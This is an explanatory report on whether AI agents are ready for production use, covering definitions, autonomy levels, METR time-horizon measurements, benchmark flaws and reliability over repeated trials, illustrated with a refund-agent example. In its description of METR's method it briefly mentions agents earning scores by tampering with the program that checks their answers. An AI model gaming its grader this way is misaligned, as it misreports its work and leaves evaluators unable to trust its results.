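# Are AI agents ready for production? The evidence on capability, reliability and governance

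## What an AI agent is and what production readiness means

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes in information, plans, and acts through other software over several steps toward a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Organisations now use agents to write and test software, search documents, fill in web forms and answer customers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and another that helps software engineers sort through incidents. People disagree about whether agents are dependable enough for routine use, and about whether anyone can properly direct, check and answer for what they do.

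There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different senses since the 1970s, and the companies that sell agents still emphasize different properties. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasizes the result, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) limits the term to compound software systems that include at least one AI model and take actions in an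 environment, which is close to the definition above. The vagueness causes practical problems. In a user study cited in *Defining AI Agents*, participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

### The loop and its parts

An AI customer-service agent at an online shop might receive a message from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked and who wants a refund. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and sees that it was delivered 34 days ago. It then searches the shop's refund policy, which allows returns within 30 days but makes an exception for goods damaged in transit, so it asks the customer for a photograph. After receiving the photograph, the agent either instructs the payment system to issue a refund or refuses and explains why. If it has ordered a refund, it reads the payment system's reply in case the payment failed, and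 only then closes the case.

At every step, the agent takes in something new, works out what to do next, does it, and takes in the result. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Feedback such as the photograph and the payment system's reply gives the agent information about the real situation, which a model working alone could only guess at. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, needs a person, or reaches a limit that its builders set, such as a maximum number of steps.

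Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop down formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in view of the context $c_t$. The context is the whole history so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct added language to the actions an agent can take. The agent chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of actions on the outside world, such as a search, and $L$ is the set of possible texts. A text from $L$, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and gets no response from it, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it. In the kettle case, a thought might be that the order is past 30 days but the policy exempts transit damage, so the agent should ask for proof.

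The formula also shows why agents fail in ways that a single answer cannot. Each action depends on the whole context, so an early mistake can affect every later step. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order, it may complete the policy search, decision and payment without further error and still pay the wrong person. Anthropic warns developers that errors can compound this way and advises extensive testing in closed environments.

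The refund agent has five parts. The model reads the customer's messages and chooses what to do. The instructions, which developers write in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and the shop's rules. The tools are functions the model can call: an order lookup, a policy search and a payment function. Memory holds whatever the agent needs beyond the current message, such as the customer's earlier complaints. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, whose data it may use them on, and how much money it may pay out.

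The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, naming the tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request or rejects it. A rule in the model's instructions, such as a refund limit of €100, therefore works only as long as the model follows it, whereas the same rule in the payment software applies whatever the model writes.

### Chatbots, fixed automation and degrees of autonomy

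Given the same complaint, a chatbot would explain the refund policy and leave the customer to fill in a form. Fixed automation would issue the refund, but only if the order met conditions a programmer had set in advance, such as being under 30 days old and costing less than €50. Anthropic uses the term "workflows" for systems between fixed automation and agents, in which language models perform some of the steps but predefined code decides their order. A workflow might have a model sort each message into refund requests, general questions and technical faults, then pass it to the matching procedure. In an agent, the model chooses the steps. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where consistency matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. By that advice, many refund requests would not need an agent.

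Engineers were grading systems by their degree of autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each defined by the role it leaves to the user. Here are the five levels for the refund agent, with a support employee as the user.

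| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds the order or summarises the policy when the employee, who handles the case, asks for it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the employee, who can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the case, but asks the employee's opinion, for instance on whether a photograph shows transit damage |
| 4 | Approver | Acts alone except in listed situations, such as refunds above €100, which need the employee's approval |
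| 5 | Observer | Settles every case while the employee can only watch |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools available to the agent. An agent that works all night without supervision but can only issue €5 vouchers has much autonomy and little agency, while one that can use the payment system and customer accounts but must ask before every step has much agency and little autonomy. They accept that capability may influence autonomy in practice. There is commercial pressure to give capable agents more autonomy, since an agent that needs approval for every refund saves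 less labour.

### From research prototypes to agent teams, 2022–2026

Today's kind of AI agent dates back to October 2022, when Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. They gave an existing Google model, PaLM-540B, a few worked examples. Using ReAct, it beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text-based game and by 10 in a simulated web shop. On questions that required several Wikipedia look-ups, it got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% the same model got by reasoning without look-ups. The researchers read a sample of wrong answers and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

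In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) described a model trained to decide which tools to call, when, and with what inputs. It needed only a handful of demonstrations for each tool, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. AutoGPT brought the idea to a wider public after its developer announced it on 30 March 2023, in a post reproduced by DirectIndustry (2023). Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes the program as "an experimental open-source application" that chains together the "thoughts" of OpenAI's GPT-4 to pursue a goal the user sets. It could ask permission before each step or, in a continuous mode, run without asking. It often got stuck in loops, much as ReAct had, and it was expensive to run.

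These systems worked through text and programming interfaces. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic opened a public test of a model that operates a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and reports that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. That model is now two years old. Google DeepMind released a browser agent, Project Mariner, as a research prototype on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI launched its own, Operator, on 23 January 2025.

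During 2025 companies began to give agents real programming work. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since March 2025, according to *Working at the frontier*, a customer story Anthropic published as marketing. By February 2026 Claude Code supported agent teams, in which a lead agent delegates to others that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). In July 2026 Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reported that an agent was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's own product-engineering code changes. That is production use, though a team that builds a coding agent is about the most favourable setting for one.

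The largest teams so far have worked on mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August before either proof, is more cautious and holds that true multiagent systems "are still in their infancy". Agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting peers without a clear hierarchy. The two findings are compatible because a program can accept or reject a formal proof, while work such as handling refunds has no such check.

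### Demonstration, pilot and production

A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task at least once, under conditions that its builders chose. The shop's developers might pick ten complaints and show the managers how the agent settles them. A pilot is a limited trial with real users. The agent might handle complaints from one region for a month, with an employee approving each refund. Production is routine use on real work with real consequences. The survey by Pan and colleagues uses similar categories. Its "active production" category covers only systems in full use by their intended users in live operation. Separate categories cover pilots with a controlled group, prototypes that may become products, and research artefacts that were never meant to be deployed.

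Production at scale has no agreed threshold. In the same survey, which ran from July to October 2025, 43% of the systems served hundreds of users a day, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million. Higher volume reveals rare mistakes but makes it harder for people to review every case. Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake in each case. A demonstration of ten cases will almost certainly include no such mistakes, and a pilot of 500 has roughly a 40% chance of including at least one. At 20,000 complaints a day, the shop should expect about 20 such mistakes daily, with no employee reading every case.

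Published figures often combine these stages. Pan and colleagues received 306 valid responses, kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or in pilot, and called all 86 "deployed agents". That is a reasonable choice for studying how builders work, but it means their percentages for deployed agents include pilots as well as systems in production.

### What readiness requires

Capability is what an agent can do in tests. Reliability is how consistently it behaves correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. A refund agent can be capable without being reliable. For example, it might correctly settle a complaint about a cracked kettle on Monday, then refuse the same complaint on Tuesday because the customer wrote in capitals and left out the order number.

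Governance is how people direct an agent and answer for what it does. It covers who owns the agent, what it may do, who approves what, how people monitor it and which records they keep. An agent can be reliable and lack all of this. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days in January and nobody is responsible for updating the policy document, the agent will consistently refuse refunds after 30 days. When customers complain, no one will be able to find out who approved the rule or how many people it affected. An agent can also be governed but unreliable. The shop's agent could have a named owner, a spending limit, full logs and a complaints procedure, and still misread every third message.

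Assurance is evidence that a system meets stated requirements, preferably checked by someone independent. The shop may have a written governance rule that the agent cannot refund more than €100, but it has no assurance that the rule works until someone has tried to make the agent refund €500 and seen the payment software block the attempt.

Production readiness draws on all of these. It is evidence that a given agent can be used safely, lawfully and accountably for a stated purpose. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues that capability is only one component of readiness, and treats readiness as a property of the whole arrangement, including the model, the information that surrounds it, the legal obligations and the controls. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops software for testing agents and scoring their readiness, so he has an interest in persuading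 companies that capability tests are not enough. The distinction holds without his score, because passing a capability test does not show that an agent can be trusted with sensitive access.

Readiness therefore depends on the agent and its use, so the question "Is agentic AI ready?" has no single answer. The same refund agent may be ready to draft replies that an employee reads before sending, but not to pay out €500 unsupervised. It may suit a shop that sells kettles but not a pharmacy, where a wrong answer about a return could leave a patient without treatment. It may also stop being ready if the shop changes the model, the policy or the tools.

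People still make two general claims about AI agents that evidence can help assess. The first is that agents are ready for production. In its defensible form, this means that for many ordinary uses organisations already have good evidence that an agent works safely, lawfully and accountably. The second is that there is a capability-governance gap, meaning that what agents can do has grown faster than the means of directing, checking and answering for them. Governance could therefore improve every year and still fall further behind. Because readiness includes governance, a wide gap would count against readiness even where agents perform well.

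## Capability tests and how fast they have risen

Most evidence on what AI agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. They let researchers compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. But a score is hard to interpret unless the difficulty of the tasks is known, since 70% on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by finding out how long each task takes a skilled person. It then looks for the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and calls that length the agent's time horizon.

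### How METR estimates a time horizon

In January 2026 METR had 228 test tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can mark. Each must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

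Next, METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR discards their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

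The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its loop, and tests the resulting agent on a small practice set to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent earned a score without properly completing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the answer, and rescore them. An evaluation takes at least a week or two.

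Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the agent's record of successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, which is why $h$ is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives shorter horizons for higher success rates.

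The formula predicts that an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6 will succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. At this $\beta$, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had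 mixed results on the rest. A user may therefore learn more from knowing which third a job belongs to than from knowing the horizon.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR repeated its measurements on the enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five estimates below come from METR's report on those measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The sixth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which METR researcher Cotra wrote in March 2026.

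| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

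The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged suite had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them. With so few hard tasks, one or two lucky successes can change the estimate a lot. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded that progress had been faster than she forecast. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and within weeks a model had reached roughly half of that. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

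Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. That estimate excludes the cost of designing the tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, somewhat less than the "work week" in some press accounts, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models also usually matched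 or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The first and last points alone give a slightly slower rate than the published one. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. The published rate, about 110 days, describes a trend, which need not pass through those two points. It also doesn't indicate a new acceleration, because it falls between two earlier estimates. On the January suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

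The horizon estimates are uncertain. When METR changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The table's horizons for 2025 models are therefore probably a little too high.

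The human times are another weak point, because METR treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the normal difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks could make the trend itself wrong. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

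A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with how long it takes people, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation with the logarithm of that time. On METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably overstates progress in those two years. This does not account for the growth since then, which has all been in the range where difficulty climbs steadily.

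The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of progress more than any of this does. Switching to the January suite alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The evidence for very fast growth on this kind of work is strong, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes.

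### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

METR warns against concluding that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of an employee's work. The contractors who do METR's tasks know nothing about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner. Much of that employee's work also depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and METR leaves such work out to keep the comparison between people and agents fair.

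The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has a clear goal and is scored automatically, whereas a job usually involves other people and has results that no program can score. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result and not only whether it passed the automatic check. The refund agent described earlier would face this kind of mess when a customer sends the wrong photograph, changes their story, or asks for something the policy does not mention.

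Most of METR's evidence is about software. When its researchers looked at other fields, they found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and they expect horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The 27-hour figure therefore can't be applied to insurance or customer service, but the similar growth elsewhere gives some reason to expect that agents in those fields are improving quickly too.

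For most uses, an agent with a 50% success rate is interesting but far from dependable. A shop could not use a refund agent that got half its cases wrong. The same rate can still be useful for some software work, because a program can test each attempt and the team can discard the failures. That requires a test that is trustworthy and easy to run, and it only helps with tasks the agent sometimes gets right. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so running it again would not have helped with those.

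*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the harshest version of this criticism. Naam compares projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies, and finds the projected horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Because the comparison uses projections, it is stronger evidence against using METR's chart to forecast real work than against METR's measurements. Naam accepts that benchmark makers had no such company data until recently. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tests need tasks that a machine can mark and those tend to be clear-cut.

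### Tasks that need judgement

METR has started to test models on work without checkable answers. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers might use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

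Models are getting better at this kind of work, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, released in autumn 2026, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run. There is no doubling-time estimate for such work, and METR may not have one soon. Faisal notes that there are few judgement tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

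The way companies train models probably explains part of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result immediately, as it can with most code and mathematics. It is harder for decisions such as which research project to start, whose results may take years to appear. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

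This matters for organisations choosing where to use agents. Some of the refund agent's work is easy to check, such as whether the order is more than 30 days old. Other parts take judgement, such as deciding from a photograph whether an item cracked in transit or after delivery, and the fastest-rising AI test scores are weak evidence of how well an agent will do this.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

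Even checkable tests eventually stop being informative. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and tries to fix the problem. It passes if the changed code passes the project's tests. For about a year and a half, companies reported their scores on the benchmark with almost every new model.

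OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark it had helped create had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems during training. The projects and their developers' fixes are public, so a model may be remembering an answer rather than working it out. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this if it requires a detail that the problem report never mentions, such as a particular function name. Near the top of the scale, an extra point might therefore reflect better memory or a lucky guess about a name rather than skill.

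The tests could also be too generous. In March 2026 METR looked at fixes by recent agents that had passed, and found that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of them into the main code. METR's *Notes* warn that a naive reading of the scores may therefore overestimate how useful agents are, at least without more human feedback or more effort to get good work out of them. Code that passes its tests can still be hard to read or make the next fault harder to find, and both matter to maintainers because they have to work with the code afterwards.

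Benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified also have problems. When Epoch AI reviewed several in October 2026, it judged three to be flawed and only one to be sound, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists further reasons why scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without regard to what a person can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark.

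### Tests closer to paid work

Newer benchmarks try to measure whether an employer or client would accept an agent's work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, addresses the problem METR found with SWE-bench Verified. It grades an agent's code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, so working code that no maintainer would want does not count as a success. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, met this stricter standard 49.1% of the time, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

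*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on work beyond software, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours and earned about $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard, with no partial credit.

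In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of projects successfully. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's announcement. This more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months is probably the best evidence that agents' rapid improvement is not confined to code, because the projects are jobs that someone paid for and people judge the results. The best agent still failed on a little under 60% of projects, so a client who hired it for every project would have been better served by the freelancer more often than not, and would have had to inspect each piece of work to find out which.

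Like other tests, the index simplifies some aspects of real work. It leaves out jobs that depend on talking with a client or working in a team, and it supplies all the material at the start. Epoch AI's researchers tried to make their test more realistic by giving six models 11 tasks that the organisation does regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as the staff do, and the researchers marked the results by the standards they apply to employees.

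Hong and colleagues reported that in October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score counts how many listed requirements a model met, so it is more lenient than the Remote Labor Index's score, and a model can earn many points without producing anything Epoch would publish. Epoch later tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its own index of AI capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six models compared met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

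Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's work relies heavily on writing and judgement, where agents are weakest. Still, the same model that matches or beats freelancers on two projects in five did not meet the standard of an ordinary colleague at Epoch. This may be partly because a freelancer's brief contains most of the information the job requires, while an employee has to know the organisation or learn about it.

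## Reliability over repeated trials

Most benchmark scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again. Researchers test this by running an agent several times on the same task, or by changing details that should make no difference, such as the wording of the request.

### How errors add up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it completes the same task 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

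This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but real agents often do. If the refund agent mistypes an order number and the payment system rejects it, the agent can look the number up and try again. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, so its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

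Steps also tend to fail together. An agent that misreads the policy in one case out of 20, and gets every step of that case wrong, has a 95% success rate per step and still completes 95% of its cases. The 36% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. It applies best to long chains of separate actions with no check on each result.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

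Researchers use two measures for repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$. If the agent has the same independent chance $p$ on every attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can run eight attempts through a reliable test and keep one that works. For the refund agent, pass^k is the better measure because every answer goes to a customer.

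Agents with the same average score can behave very differently. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while a consistent agent always completes the same nine tenths of the tasks and fails the rest. Both have an accuracy of 90%. But the erratic agent's pass^8, the chance that it completes a task in all eight runs, is only 43%, while the consistent agent's is still 90%.

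The consistent agent is much easier to use. If it always fails on photographs of damage, the shop can discover this in testing and send those cases to employees, although it needs a way to recognise the difficult tenth before the agent acts. The erratic agent might fail on any case, so employees would have to check them all.

Real agents are a mixture of the two. GPT-5, for example, succeeded in some runs and failed in others on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Some of the earliest figures come from *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. On its airline tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 46.0% of the time in a single run, but succeeded in all four of four runs on only 22.5% of tasks. An agent with an independent 46% chance on every task would have managed four in a row only 4.5% of the time.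 Claude's failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, though it was far from consistent.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

METR's 27-hour horizon describes tasks that an agent completes half the time, and most organisations need a much higher rate. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one into the other in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Success then falls with the length of the task in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is the half-life:

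$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The longest task that an agent completes with probability $p$ is therefore:

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For a 27-hour horizon, the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 90% at 4.1 hours, 99% at 23 minutes and 99.9% at just over 2 minutes. Nobody has measured these figures. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

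Under the same assumptions, agents reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it needs about six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. Ord estimated this delay at roughly four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. If they continued to double every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, the delay would be about 22 months.

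The constant-rate model fits METR's 80% horizons only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), METR's original study, found that 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts that they are only about three times shorter.

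Even this is a weak test, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. The curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use to study failures and deaths:

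$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes with the length of the task. The rate is constant when $k$ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people.

This persuaded Ord to revise his view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the failure rate falls during a task, agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The table below applies three models to a 27-hour horizon. For METR's curve, it uses a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For the Weibull model, it uses a $k$ of 0.6, which Ord gives as typical.

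| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The data don't show which model is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull model fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for another seven. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull model gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve. That gap is even wider than the one in the table, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Since both alternatives give shorter times than the constant-rate model, 23 minutes is more likely to be too long than too short.

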